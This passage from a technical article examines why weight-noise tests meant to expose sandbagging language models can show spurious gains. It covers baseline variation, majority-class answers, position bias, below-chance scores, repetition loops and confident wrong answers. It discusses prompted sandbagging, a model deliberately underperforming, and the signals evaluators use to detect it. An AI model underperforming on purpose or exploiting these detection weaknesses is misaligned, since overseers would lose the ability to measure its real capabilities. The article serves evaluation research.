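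A similar mechanism may help explain why reinforcement learning with random or spurious rewards sometimes improves a model, a 2025 finding by Shao and colleagues that Gan and Isola cite. Gan and Isola suggest that when most random weight changes help on a task, even training that pushes the model in the wrong direction can help by chance. Such training may well be fixing the model's formatting, since many different weight changes could do that, but Gan and Isola don't test this.

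### How much the baseline can vary

A measured gain is unreliable if the baseline is unreliable. When Dufour and colleagues reran the tests with Gan and Isola's prompts and graders, they got very different baselines for some models. The table compares the scores before and after a vote among 50 copies of each model with noise added to their weights. The improvement ratio is in brackets. MBPP is a set of short Python programming problems, and USPTO is the chemistry test, in which the model sorts reactions into ten classes.

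| Model and test | Gan and Isola | Dufour and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MATH-500 | 19.8 → 35.3 (1.78) | 29.0 → 39.3 (1.36) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MBPP | 30.9 → 46.2 (1.50) | 27.0 → 27.2 (1.01) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, USPTO | 30.2 → 34.3 (1.14) | 6.3 → 31.9 (5.1) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, USPTO | 38.5 → 42.3 (1.10) | 7.0 → 31.9 (4.6) |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 60.6 → 73.7 (1.22) | 51.0 → 70.0 (1.37) |

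These rows show some of the largest disagreements, while the two sets of results are much closer on GSM8K. The cause of the differences is unclear, and grading is only one possibility. But for the 1.5B model on the chemistry test, one team's numbers give a ratio typical of an honest model, and the other's give a ratio that would look like strong evidence of sandbagging, though nobody has suggested that the model was sandbagging.

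The ratio of the new score to the baseline means very little when the baseline is close to zero. Gan and Isola's smallest Qwen model rose from 0.1% to 8.4% on the Countdown puzzle, a ratio of 84. In the rerun it rose from 0.3% to 12.6%, a ratio of 42. Dufour and colleagues leave this model's Countdown results out of their conclusions because the original model can't do the task.

A short limit on answer length can also lower the baseline score, because the grader can't find a final answer in a solution that was cut off before its last line. In the rerun, OLMo could write up to 1,024 tokens per answer and scored 51.0% on MATH-500. Dufour and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens in their other experiments, and the same model scored 63.3%. Doubling the limit raised the score by 12 points and reduced the apparent benefit of weight noise with 5,000 copies from a ratio of 1.37 to 1.27.

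### Gains from naming the most common answer

Even when the grader parses every answer correctly, a model can score higher by giving one answer more often. On the version of USPTO that Dufour and colleagues used, the most common reaction class is the correct answer to 31.9% of the test questions, so a program that always named this class would get that score without looking at the reaction.

In the rerun, the 1.5B and 3B Qwen models started at 6.3% and 7.0% and ended up at exactly this score, whether the vote was among noised copies or copies with biased logits. They could have at least quadrupled their scores without learning to distinguish any reactions. The smallest Qwen model already scored 31.9% before anyone added noise, more than four times the 3B model's score, presumably because it always named the most common class.

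The shift was partly complete in an experiment with fewer copies. With 1,000 to select from, a vote of weight-noised copies of the 1.5B model scored 24.9% and named the most common class on 76% of the questions. A vote of ordinary samples scored at most 6.9% at any temperature. The noised copies still did worse than the program that always gives the same answer, although judging by accuracy alone, noise seems to have revealed a chemical ability that ordinary sampling couldn't reach.

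Balanced accuracy is a better measure here. It is the unweighted average of a model's accuracy on each class, so a model that always names the same one of ten classes scores 10%, no matter how common that class is.

With OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the two measures disagree about which kind of noise worked better:

| Vote of 50 copies, selected from 1,000 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
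| Logit bias | 42.7% | 26.7% |
| Weight noise | 39.4% | 29.7% |

The logit-bias copies got more questions right because they named the most common class more often, but they were worse at telling the classes apart. The difference in plain accuracy also isn't very stable. When Dufour and colleagues used Gan and Isola's settings with 5,000 copies, weight noise scored 42.6% and the logit bias scored 39.8%.

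Naming the most common class more often can't explain all of OLMo's gain on this test, since both votes score well above 31.9%. But the original model scored 28.6%, which is below that level, so the first few points of any gain could come from a change in how often it names each class.

The same researchers found a clearer case in image classifiers, where they could calculate the best shift directly. For each class $c$, they added a fixed number to the logit:

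$$b_c = \log \pi_{\text{true}}(c) - \log \pi_{\text{pred}}(c)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{true}}(c)$ is how often class $c$ occurs in a set of validation images, and $\pi_{\text{pred}}(c)$ is how often the classifier predicts it. The formula makes the classifier predict a class more often if it had been predicting that class too rarely. It involves no randomness and doesn't change what the classifier detects in an image.

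Waterbirds is a set of bird photographs, some with misleading backgrounds. This correction raised accuracy on its worst group of images from 78.9% to 83.9%, and selecting and combining random logit biases gained the same five points. On satellite images from a different period or region than the training images, the correction gained 3.7 points in the worst region and random biases gained 6.2. Adding noise to the weights gained at most one point on either test. On a balanced version of ImageNet, where the class frequencies already matched, none of the noise methods made a real difference. This suggests that the random biases were mostly correcting how often the classifier gave each answer.

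### Favoured positions in multiple-choice tests

A language model can also favour a position in the list of options. Cacioli's pilot gave three small models 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, and asked for a single letter. Under ordinary instructions, Llama-3-8B spread its answers almost evenly over the ten letters. When told to underperform, it chose E 31.8% of the time and F 26.1% of the time, regardless of which answer was right. This instruction raised its accuracy by 32.7 percentage points on physics questions whose right answer was E and lowered it by 22.7 points on those whose right answer was A.

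The fixed order of the exam's options might have caused this, so a follow-up study, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), rotated the ten options by a random number of places for each question. Llama's total accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7% when the prompt told it to underperform. It chose E for 51.2% of the questions in their original order and 49.9% after the rotation, although the text beside the letter had changed. After the rotation, it got 72.1% of questions right when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A.

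The habit was only a tendency. Cacioli had planned to treat it as confirmed only if more than half of the individual answers kept the same letter after the rotation, and 37.3% did. The other two models largely ignored the instruction to underperform, so the evidence for this way of sandbagging comes from one model with eight billion parameters.

Neither study used noise, but together they suggest that a model prompted to sandbag may choose answers by position, without first working out the right answer and avoiding it, and that noise might disrupt this habit. An honest model can have a weaker version of the habit. In the pilot, Phi-3.5-mini chose J for 18.8% of its answers under ordinary instructions, almost twice as often as an even spread would give. On a 100-question test, that is about nine extra Js. If noise replaced those nine with the model's next choice, and it got four of them right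 instead of one, its score would rise from 42% to 45%, a ratio of 1.07.

Part of Phi's preference may have come from the exam, though. When Cacioli rotated the options and told Phi to underperform, it most often answered D.

A model's habit of choosing the same answer position can produce a larger gain if the right answers aren't spread evenly. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and the right answer is C for 32 questions and A for 20. A model that always answers A scores 20%. If noise makes it always answer C, it scores 32%, which is 1.6 times as high, without knowing any of the answers. The gain would also appear on new questions if their answer key had the same imbalance.

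Rotating the options removes this advantage and seems to have very little effect on honest models' accuracy. In Cacioli's follow-up, rotation changed the accuracy of the three models by 0.65 points or less under ordinary instructions. But rotation keeps the options in the same relative order, and accuracy changed much more in earlier studies that reordered them more thoroughly.

### Baselines below chance

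Some of the most misleading ratios come from models that start below chance. Psychologists who assess patients for feigned memory loss treat below-chance scores as evidence of deception. On a test with two options per question, someone who remembers nothing should get about half the questions right, so someone who gets far fewer right must know many of the answers and be avoiding them.

Cacioli tested whether this reasoning would expose sandbagging models. The questions had ten options, so chance was 10%. When three models were told to underperform on four subjects, none of the 12 combinations fell below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%. When told to pick the option least likely to be correct, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 2.4% in economics, and Phi-3.5-mini scored 3.0% in both psychology and economics. Llama-3-8B did not fall below chance under any of the instructions.

 

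When the baseline is below chance, noise can raise the score by destroying knowledge. Suppose noise replaces a fraction $\lambda$ of a model's answers with random guesses among $k$ options. If the baseline is $b$, the new score is

$$(1 - \lambda)\,b + \frac{\lambda}{k}$$

This is higher than $b$ whenever $b$ is below $1/k$. With a baseline of 2.4% and ten options, replacing half of the answers with guesses gives 6.2%, a ratio of 2.6. If every answer became a guess, the ratios would be:

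| Model and test | Baseline | Ratio if every answer were a guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, picking the least likely option in economics | 2.4% | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, USPTO | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, USPTO | 7.0% | 1.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, told to underperform | 21.7% | 0.5 |

The first model was following an instruction to choose badly, but the two models in the chemistry test had no such instruction. An honest model can score below chance if the grader rejects many of its answers, or if it keeps naming a class that is rarely correct. Llama scored above chance even when it was underperforming, so guessing would have lowered its score further and could not explain a rise.

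Guessing can raise a model's score only if the noise leaves the answer format intact, and very strong noise usually breaks it. The risk that guessing will inflate the score is greatest at intermediate noise levels, where the model still writes a valid letter but chooses it almost at random.

Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.3 in the first noise study is hard to interpret because its baseline was below 10%, well under the 25% expected from guessing among four options. If the baseline was 2.4%, guessing alone would produce a ratio of 10.4. If it was 8%, the noised copy must have scored about 82%, which guessing can't explain. The ratio is nearly the same in both cases, so an evaluator needs the scores to tell them apart.

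The noised score should also beat the best score possible from giving the same answer to every question, which can be much higher than chance. On the chemistry test, random guessing scores 10%, but always naming the most common class scores 31.9%. The noised 1.5B and 3B Qwen models scored no higher than 31.9%.

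## Repetition loops and answers that never finish

Sometimes a model repeats the same words until it reaches the token limit, which is the maximum answer length the evaluator allows. The grader finds no final answer and marks the question wrong, even if the model could have solved it. Noise can raise the score by keeping the model out of these loops. This effect matters most for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, and for tests that use greedy decoding.

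*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a competition maths problem about arranging twelve letters into six two-letter words. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small reasoning model, correctly worked out how many ways there are to pair the letters. It then repeated without end that each word consists of its two letters in alphabetical order.

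### Why greedy decoding traps a model

Loops are an old problem. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) drew wide attention to the repetitive text that models write at low temperatures. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) showed that a token's probability rises almost steadily as the sentence containing it is repeated.

Suppose a model has just repeated a sentence and gives an 80% probability to starting it again and 20% to moving on. With ordinary sampling, it moves on one time in five. With greedy decoding, it always starts the sentence again, and each new copy makes another repeat more likely.

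Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, state the condition exactly. Let $q$ be the probability of the token that continues the loop and $\tilde{q}$ the probability of its strongest rival. Greedy decoding continues the loop whenever $q > \tilde{q}$. If this holds at every position in the repeated text, and goes on holding in later copies, the model can't get out. With sampling, the chance that a loop survives $m$ more copies is

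$$\prod_{j=k}^{k+m-1} Q_j$$

where $k$ is the number of copies so far and $Q_j$ is the probability of completing one more copy after $j$ of them. If $Q_j$ stayed at 0.8, only 11% of loops would survive ten more copies. But it usually rises. Chen and Wang repeated sentences and other short texts up to 200 times in the input of 11 models. By the end, the median probability of the next loop token was above 99.8% in ten of them.

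This rise has several possible explanations. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found that looping correlates strongly with repetition in the training data. Pipis and colleagues showed in a toy model that when only one training example in a thousand was a loop, the model became nearly certain to continue any loop it had been in for a while. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, point to attention. The models they examined attend mainly to the start of the text and to the most recent tokens, which in a long loop are all copies.

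### How a small change in the logits helps

When the loop token has a probability of 80% and its rival has 20%, the loop token's logit is only $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$ higher. With a fixed random logit bias at $\sigma = 1$, the formula from the previous section gives a 16% chance of reversing their order. Once the loop token reaches 99.9%, the gap is at least 6.9 and the chance falls to about one in two million. In a real loop, a change to any of the repeated tokens could end the repetition, but noise is still far more likely to prevent a loop than to break an established one. Weight noise is present from the first token, so it can change the model's output before any loop begins.

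Sampling gives the model another chance to leave a loop with each repetition, but a noised copy with greedy decoding is still deterministic, so it can get stuck in a loop just as the original can. The noised copy may also loop on questions that the original finished. An evaluator who reports the best of many copies will tend to pick one in which the noise removed more loops than it added.

### How often reasoning models loop

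Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, an American school maths contest. For each problem they generated 20 answers at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens and no penalty for repetition. They counted an answer as looping if the same run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. The rates under greedy decoding were:

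| Model | Answers that looped |
| --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Looping fell as the temperature rose, and larger models in the same family looped less. Most models also looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% of its answers to the easiest.

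Duan and colleagues built a test meant to cause loops, called LoopBench. It has 700 problems, such as calculating a square root to hundreds of decimal places or working out who is lying in a circle of 30 people. They ran open models at three temperatures, and these are some of the shares that looped:

| Model | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92% | 62% | 19% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 76% | 56% | 15% |
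| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 67% | 50% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 29% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 37% | 27% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 31% | 19% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 53% | 41% | 48% |

The higher temperatures came with looser limits on which tokens the model could choose, so temperature may not explain the whole drop. Raising the temperature also didn't help every model. Phi-4-reasoning looped more at 1.0 than at 0.6.

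Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. But the R1-Distill-Qwen models that Duan and colleagues tested do loop less as they get larger, and only the Qwen3 models don't. Size may matter mostly for models that learned by imitating a much stronger one, as the R1-Distill models did.

Loop rates also depend heavily on the test and the settings. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 17% of AIME 2025 problems when Duan and colleagues ran it at a temperature of 0.1, and on 49% in Pipis and colleagues' greedy runs. Duan and colleagues also used a mild repetition penalty and defined a loop differently. Commercial models looped less. With their thinking modes on, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 looped on about 5% of LoopBench and never on AIME 2025.

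### Hard steps and easy repetitions

Pipis and colleagues attribute looping to errors in learning. OpenThinker3-1.5B is a "student" trained on reasoning written by a larger "teacher", QwQ-32B. The student loops on 30% of its answers and the teacher on 4%, but a student that had learned to imitate its teacher perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher does.

They describe two ways this can happen. One begins with a step that is hard to learn. Suppose that at some point the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and goes back to restate something 30% of the time. The student can't tell which of five possible steps is right, so it spreads the 70% evenly and gives each step 14%. Restating is easy to learn and keeps its 30%. In general, if the teacher restates with probability $p$ and the student can't distinguish $n$ possible steps, restating becomes the student's top choice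 whenever

$$p > \frac{1-p}{n}$$

Greedy decoding then picks it every time, even though the student gives most of its probability to moving forward.

The other way requires only small errors. If several next steps are equally good, the student may be slightly more likely to choose one of them, and it tends to favor the same one whenever it returns to that point. It therefore keeps trying the same approach even after it has failed. OpenThinker3-1.5B did something similar on another AIME problem, where it reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several times.

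To test both explanations, the researchers trained small models to find a path through a graph with five branches, only one of which led to the goal. The models looped under greedy decoding in both cases, but higher temperatures had very different effects on their accuracy.

### Finished answers and right answers

When the models had only small errors, accuracy rose from 44% under greedy decoding to about 99% with sampling. These models could already do the task, and sampling stopped them from trying the same branch over and over.

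When the models could not identify the right branch, greedy decoding scored 5.5%, well below the 20% expected from guessing. Sampling raised accuracy to about 20%, an improvement ratio of about 3.6, because more answers finished, but the choice of branch was still no better than chance. Models trained on examples that sometimes explored wrong branches reached 72% at a temperature of 1. They needed 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner, so their success also depended on a generous token limit.

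The evidence from real models is also mixed. For the problem about the twelve letters, Pipis and colleagues cut off OpenThinker3-1.5B's answer just before its final loop and sampled 50 continuations from that model and 50 from its teacher. They had GPT-5 check each continuation for at least one of the key insights. At a temperature of 0.7, one of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's contained an insight. At a temperature of 1, eight of the student's and 32 of the teacher's did. This is a single problem, but it suggests that the student had trouble finding the key insights as well as getting out of the loop.

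The Phi-4 reasoning models often find the answer, start to present it and then endlessly repeat phrases such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." This may be why, unlike the other models, they loop more on easy problems than on hard ones. In such cases, leaving the loop could turn a failure into a correct answer without any further reasoning.

Duan and colleagues interrupted loops directly by inserting a sentence telling the model to conclude and give its answer. Depending on the model and the kind of loop, between 58% and 82% of the interrupted chains of thought then finished within 4,000 tokens. They didn't report how many of the answers were right, so these figures don't show whether accuracy improved.

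Some loops begin because the model lacks the facts to continue. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, asked Google's Gemma 4 models for long factual lists. When the smallest model listed the 88 constellations, its first 47 entries were mostly correct and the other 41 were all Volans. Editing a few of the models' weights reduced looping but didn't supply the missing facts. When allowed more tokens, the two larger models often kept correcting themselves about facts they couldn't recall, without settling on an answer.

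### How large the gain could be

Suppose a model fails 40 of a test's 500 problems because it gets stuck in loops. Adding noise stops the loops on 20 of them, and the model solves 10 of those. Before counting any losses elsewhere, the score rises by two percentage points. If the baseline was 60%, the new score is 62%, an improvement ratio of 1.03. If the noise also causes loops on five problems the model previously solved, the net gain is one point.

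The gain could be much larger for a model that loops often. With the same proportions, a loop rate of 30% gives a gain of 7.5 points, and a rate of 76% gives 19 points. A model that loops on 76% of its answers can hardly score above 24%, so a gain of 19 points would multiply its score by at least 1.8, close to the ratio Taylor and colleagues typically saw in models prompted to sandbag. But the model would probably solve fewer than half of the problems on which it escapes a loop, because most models loop more on problems that are hard for them.

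Loops probably explain little of the gains in the noise studies described so far. Most of those studies used instruction-tuned models on problems with short solutions, and a model that has to reply with a single letter can't loop. Pipis and colleagues found that some instruction-tuned models barely looped even on AIME, though Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct did loop. Loops would be more likely to affect the results of a noise test that used a reasoning model on long problems.

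### What is known about noise and loops

No published study seems to have tested directly whether Gaussian noise in the weights or activations reduces looping. The mechanism is inferred from temperature experiments and the behaviour of the logits.

The closest evidence comes from Lazaridis and colleagues, who showed that very small weight changes can reduce looping. In one Gemma model, they switched off three of 430,080 neurons. Across four models, edits of this kind reduced the number of looping answers from 46 to 12 out of 384, on prompts and random seeds that they hadn't used to choose the edits. But they had searched for neurons that affected looping, whereas random noise is untargeted.

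They also made random edits of the same size in the same layers. In several cases the chosen edits clearly worked better, which suggests that a random change usually isn't enough. The 26-billion-parameter model, and the smallest model with thinking on, showed no clear difference between the chosen and random edits. Random changes may work about as well in those two cases, or there may have been too few loops to tell.

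### Checking whether a gain comes from loops

An evaluator can count how many answers reach the token limit with and without noise, then check the questions the model got right only with noise. If the original model ran out of tokens on most of them, escaping loops may explain the gain. A model that was still making progress can also hit the limit, but doubling the limit will often let it finish, while a model stuck in a loop will usually keep repeating itself.

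Searching for repeated text can also detect loops if the rule is strict. When Pipis and colleagues used a looser rule, counting any response in which a run of 10 tokens appeared 10 times, the measured looping rate for OpenThinker3-1.5B rose from 30% to 84%. Nearly all the extra cases they checked were false alarms, such as a solution that kept using the same formula.

The evaluator should also run the original model with ordinary sampling at a moderate temperature. Developers usually recommend between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). The evaluator should compare average scores for single answers, because majority voting also raises the score. If sampling raises the score as much as noise does and reduces the number of unfinished answers by a similar amount, there is little reason to suspect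 that noise has disrupted sandbagging.

Sampling settings also affect whether a model can escape a loop. Many programs use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability such as 90%. Chen and Wang point out that once the loop token alone reaches 90%, the model has to choose it, as it would under greedy decoding. In their tests with repeated text, 71% to 100% of the loops had locked in this way by the last ten repetitions. None had locked under pure sampling, which keeps every token.

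Repetition penalties are a poor substitute for this comparison because they can damage correct answers. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes the usual trade-off, in which stronger penalties suppress loops but also harm formatting and fluency. The method it proposes, DRY, penalises a token more heavily when it would repeat a longer passage. Chen and Wang found that this part of DRY lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 14.2 points on GSM8K and MATH-500, where solutions often need to repeat an expression. A penalty could therefore cancel the gain from escaping loops, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that loops did not contribute to the noise's effect.

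## Confident wrong answers that noise overturns

Sometimes a model gives a complete, correctly formatted answer that is wrong, even though it could have answered correctly. It may have followed a misleading hint in the prompt, taken a shortcut or repeated a common but false association. Noise can turn some of these answers into correct ones. Whether this raises the average score depends on how easily noise changes the model's wrong answers compared with its right ones.

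### Right answers that come second

Texts mention Sydney far more often than Canberra, so a model asked for the capital of Australia might give Sydney a logit of 6.0 and Canberra 5.5, even if it has learned the right answer. Greedy decoding then picks Sydney every time, although a shift of just over 0.5 would reverse the order.

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for such cases in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models answering factual questions. They define the selection margin as the right answer's logit minus that of its strongest rival, so it is negative when the model chooses wrongly. In a substantial fraction of the failures, they could still decode the right answer's first token from the middle layers. In most of the models, when they raised the internal support for that token to the level typical of the model's successful answers, the token ranked first in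 the majority of failures.

Random noise is unlikely to do this as effectively, because Ruscio and Thompson knew the right answer and pushed the model straight towards it. If a layer has 4,096 activations, a random push typically has only about 1/64 of its length in any one direction. Even when the first token was right, most of the full answers were still wrong. Common words start with an advantage, but removing that advantage alone rarely recovered the answer.

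*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's activations) trained on trials where the model had chosen the wrong candidate. In one task, the probe found the right one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. But *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) warns that a probe's success is often weak evidence. A probe can pick up information that the model itself doesn't use.

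Noise usually corrects a wrong answer only when the right answer is a close second, because noise tends to move the next-highest answer into first place. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) tracked four models layer by layer as they answered short factual questions and found near misses of this kind.

### A model of margins

Take a question with two options, and let $m$ be the gap between the logit of the chosen option and that of the other one. Noise adds a random amount to this gap. If the amount follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation $s$, the answer stays the same with probability

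$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right)$$

This is the formula used earlier for a fixed logit bias, where $s = \sigma\sqrt{2}$.

Suppose a model answers 100 test questions, getting 65 right with a margin of 2 and 35 wrong with a margin of 1. With $s = 1$, noise overturns 2.3% of the right answers and 15.9% of the wrong ones. The model loses 1.5 marks and gains 5.6, so its expected accuracy rises from 65% to about 69%. If every margin is 1.5 instead, noise overturns 6.7% of both kinds. The model then loses 4.3 marks and gains 2.3, so its expected accuracy falls to about 63%.

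The table gives the expected accuracy for other amounts of noise, starting from 65% each time:

| Noise size $s$ | Right answers at 2, wrong at 1 | All answers at 1.5 | Right answers at 1, wrong at 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 65.8% | 65.0% | 63.5% |
| 1 | 69.1% | 63.0% | 55.5% |
| 2 | 65.5% | 58.2% | 50.5% |
| 3 | 61.5% | 55.7% | 49.8% |

The gain in the first column is an average over noise draws, so it doesn't depend on picking the best of many copies and should reappear on held-out questions from the same test. It is small, peaking at an improvement ratio of about 1.06, and disappears once the noise is about twice as large as at the peak.

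For a model that scores above 50%, noise helps on average only if the model holds its wrong answers more weakly than its right ones. A slight difference isn't enough, because there are more right answers to lose. In this example, wrong answers have to flip at least 1.9 times as often as right ones. If the right answers have a margin of 2, the wrong ones need a margin below about 1.7. (A model that scores below 50% on two-option questions can gain even with equal margins, because noise pulls its score towards guessing.)

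With more than two options, a wrong answer can also flip to another wrong answer. If only a third of the flipped wrong answers in the first example became right, the model would gain 1.9 marks instead of 5.6. It would still lose 1.5, so its score would be 65.4%, practically unchanged.

### How firmly models hold their wrong answers

The best evidence on margins comes from quantisation, storing a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. The rounding changes every weight slightly, much as small weight noise does, but the changes aren't random.

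*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested the margin formula on reward models, which score answers and so can choose between two. For six models with weights rounded to four bits, the share of choices that flipped at each margin was close to the formula's prediction. Across 30 combinations of model and rounding method, at least 89% of the flips had a margin of less than twice the noise size. The effects on accuracy mostly cancelled out. One model changed 2.7% of its choices but lost only 0.3 percentage points of accuracy, so about 1.2% of its choices changed from wrong to right and about 1.5% from right to wrong.

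*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) compared right and wrong answers directly in quantised language models. Right answers had larger margins on average, and rounding changed a larger share of the wrong ones. But a wrong answer often changed to another wrong option, so rounding corrected about as many answers as it spoiled. The earlier example of an honest model assumed the same balance, with noise correcting four answers and spoiling four.

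So ordinary models partly meet the condition for an average gain, but usually not enough to raise their scores much. A large average gain would require a test on which the wrong answers are unusually weak or the right answer nearly always ranks second.

Small changes almost never overturn confident answers. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) examined 19,233 questions that a 27-billion-parameter model answered with at least 90% confidence. Rounding the model's weights to eight bits changed none of those answers with either of two methods. Rounding to four bits changed four answers with one method and 28 with another.

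*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) found that models sometimes give false answers with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge. *HACK* (2025) sorts errors both by whether the model has the knowledge and by how certain it is of its answer. Under the margin model, small noise should mainly correct errors where the model has the knowledge and is uncertain. At $s = 1$, noise flips a wrong answer with a margin of 4 about three times in 100,000.

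If noise does overturn many confident errors, it must be doing more than jostling the logits. It could be weakening whatever produced the large margin. If noise lowers the margin by $d$ on average, the chance of a flip becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d - m}{s}\right)$$

With $m = 4$, $s = 1$ and $d = 3$, this is 16%. A model could therefore be confident in a wrong answer and still be easy to correct, if its confidence came from one fragile shortcut. Tice and colleagues expect noise to disrupt sandbagging first because of the same kind of fragility, but here the model is not underperforming on purpose.

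### Late layers that overwrite the right answer

Halawi and colleagues found a shortcut of this kind in 2023. They gave models up to 40 labelled examples before each question. Many benchmarks do the same with fewer examples, but here the labels were systematically wrong. For instance, positive reviews might all be labelled "negative". The models tended to copy the error.

The researchers then applied a model's final readout to its earlier layers, a method called the logit lens, to see which answer it favoured at each one. Accuracy was similar with true and false examples until a certain layer, then rose with true examples and fell with false ones. When the examples were false, each of the 11 models had an earlier layer that gave better answers than the last one.

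They also switched off the late layers altogether. Average accuracy on 14 classification tasks, in percent, was:

| Model | False examples, full model | False examples, late layers off | True examples, full model | True examples, late layers off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

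GPT-J gained ten points with false examples, an improvement ratio of 1.28, and lost only 1.5 points with true ones. The other two models, GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX, gained 2.7 and 0.9 points with false examples. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so neither of these smaller gains is clearly more than chance.

In GPT-J, much of the copying came from a few attention heads that look back at earlier examples of the same class and promote their labels. Removing five of these heads closed an average of 39% of the accuracy gap between true and false examples, while removing five random heads barely helped. The researchers had chosen the five using a toy task, so the result doesn't come from selecting heads by their effect on the test.

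GPT-J was only imitating the examples in its prompt, but an evaluator who saw its score rise by ten points when part of it stopped working might suspect sandbagging. Correct examples raised the score by 28 points, so checking the prompt would have recovered much more than a noise test, and it takes less work.

Newer models also overwrite correct answers, at least on counting tasks. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models how often a letter occurs in a word. The answer was always one, two or three, and the models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Yet a probe applied at the end of the word could read the correct count from most layers with over 80% accuracy. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer strengthened a tendency to always answer "1". Models with seven to nine billion parameters behaved similarly.

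The overwriting may be only part of the problem, though. The probe was less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model has to choose its answer, so the model had already lost some of the information.

Disrupting the process behind a wrong answer also doesn't guarantee a right one. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) traced models' miscounts of repeated words to a block 85–93% of the way through the network. Switching off that block in Llama-3.2-3B moved the output towards the correct count. But in one experiment, disabling a component at layer 14 changed the answer from 8 to 16 in some cases and never produced the correct answer, 10.

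Late layers can also correct a mistake. In *Wrong Before Right*, Deng (2026) studied pairs of short statements that differ in one detail, such as a negation or who did what to whom. The middle layers of many models leaned towards the wrong answer, and the late layers corrected it. Switching off the contribution of the last 15% of layers in Qwen2.5-7B flipped 29% of the who-did-what answers that had leaned most strongly the wrong way, compared with 3% of those that had leaned least.

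Some errors form early and stay. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) traced wrong answers about 73 sound clips and found that 85% had formed before the output layer, most of them early. Text models may differ from this audio model, but late overwriting doesn't explain all wrong answers.

In Deng's experiments, the final margin predicted moderately well which answers quantisation would change, while the middle layers' preference predicted this poorly. The middle layers' preference did help to predict which answers changed when Deng removed or simplified late layers. Gaussian weight noise affects all the weights at once, so it resembles quantisation more than layer removal. Its effect on an answer should therefore depend mostly on the margin, unless the noise happens to disrupt a shortcut unusually strongly.

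### Gains from removing parts of weight matrices

Another result from 2023 showed that damage to a model's weights can make right answers accessible. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, introduced LASER, short for layer-selective rank reduction. It starts by writing a weight matrix as a sum of simple components, ordered from largest to smallest:

$$W = \sum_i d_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad d_1 \ge d_2 \ge \dots$$

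LASER keeps the largest components and deletes the rest, sometimes 99% of them. The researchers tried this on different layers, chose the best edit on a fifth of the questions and tested it on the others. The held-out accuracies, in percent, include:

| Test | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CounterFact (facts from Wikipedia) | 13.1 → 24.0 | 35.6 → 37.6 |
| HotPotQA (open questions) | 19.6 → 19.5 | 16.5 → 17.2 |
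| FEVER (checking claims) | 50.2 → 56.2 | 59.3 → 64.5 |
| Gender from a short biography | 70.9 → 97.5 | 75.5 → 88.4 |
| Epistemic reasoning | 37.1 → 38.3 | 44.8 → 63.4 |

GPT-J's score on CounterFact rose by a factor of 1.83 without any training, even though the model was not hiding anything. The best edits were in the later layers, in the blocks that process each token separately. The same edits in early layers hurt performance.

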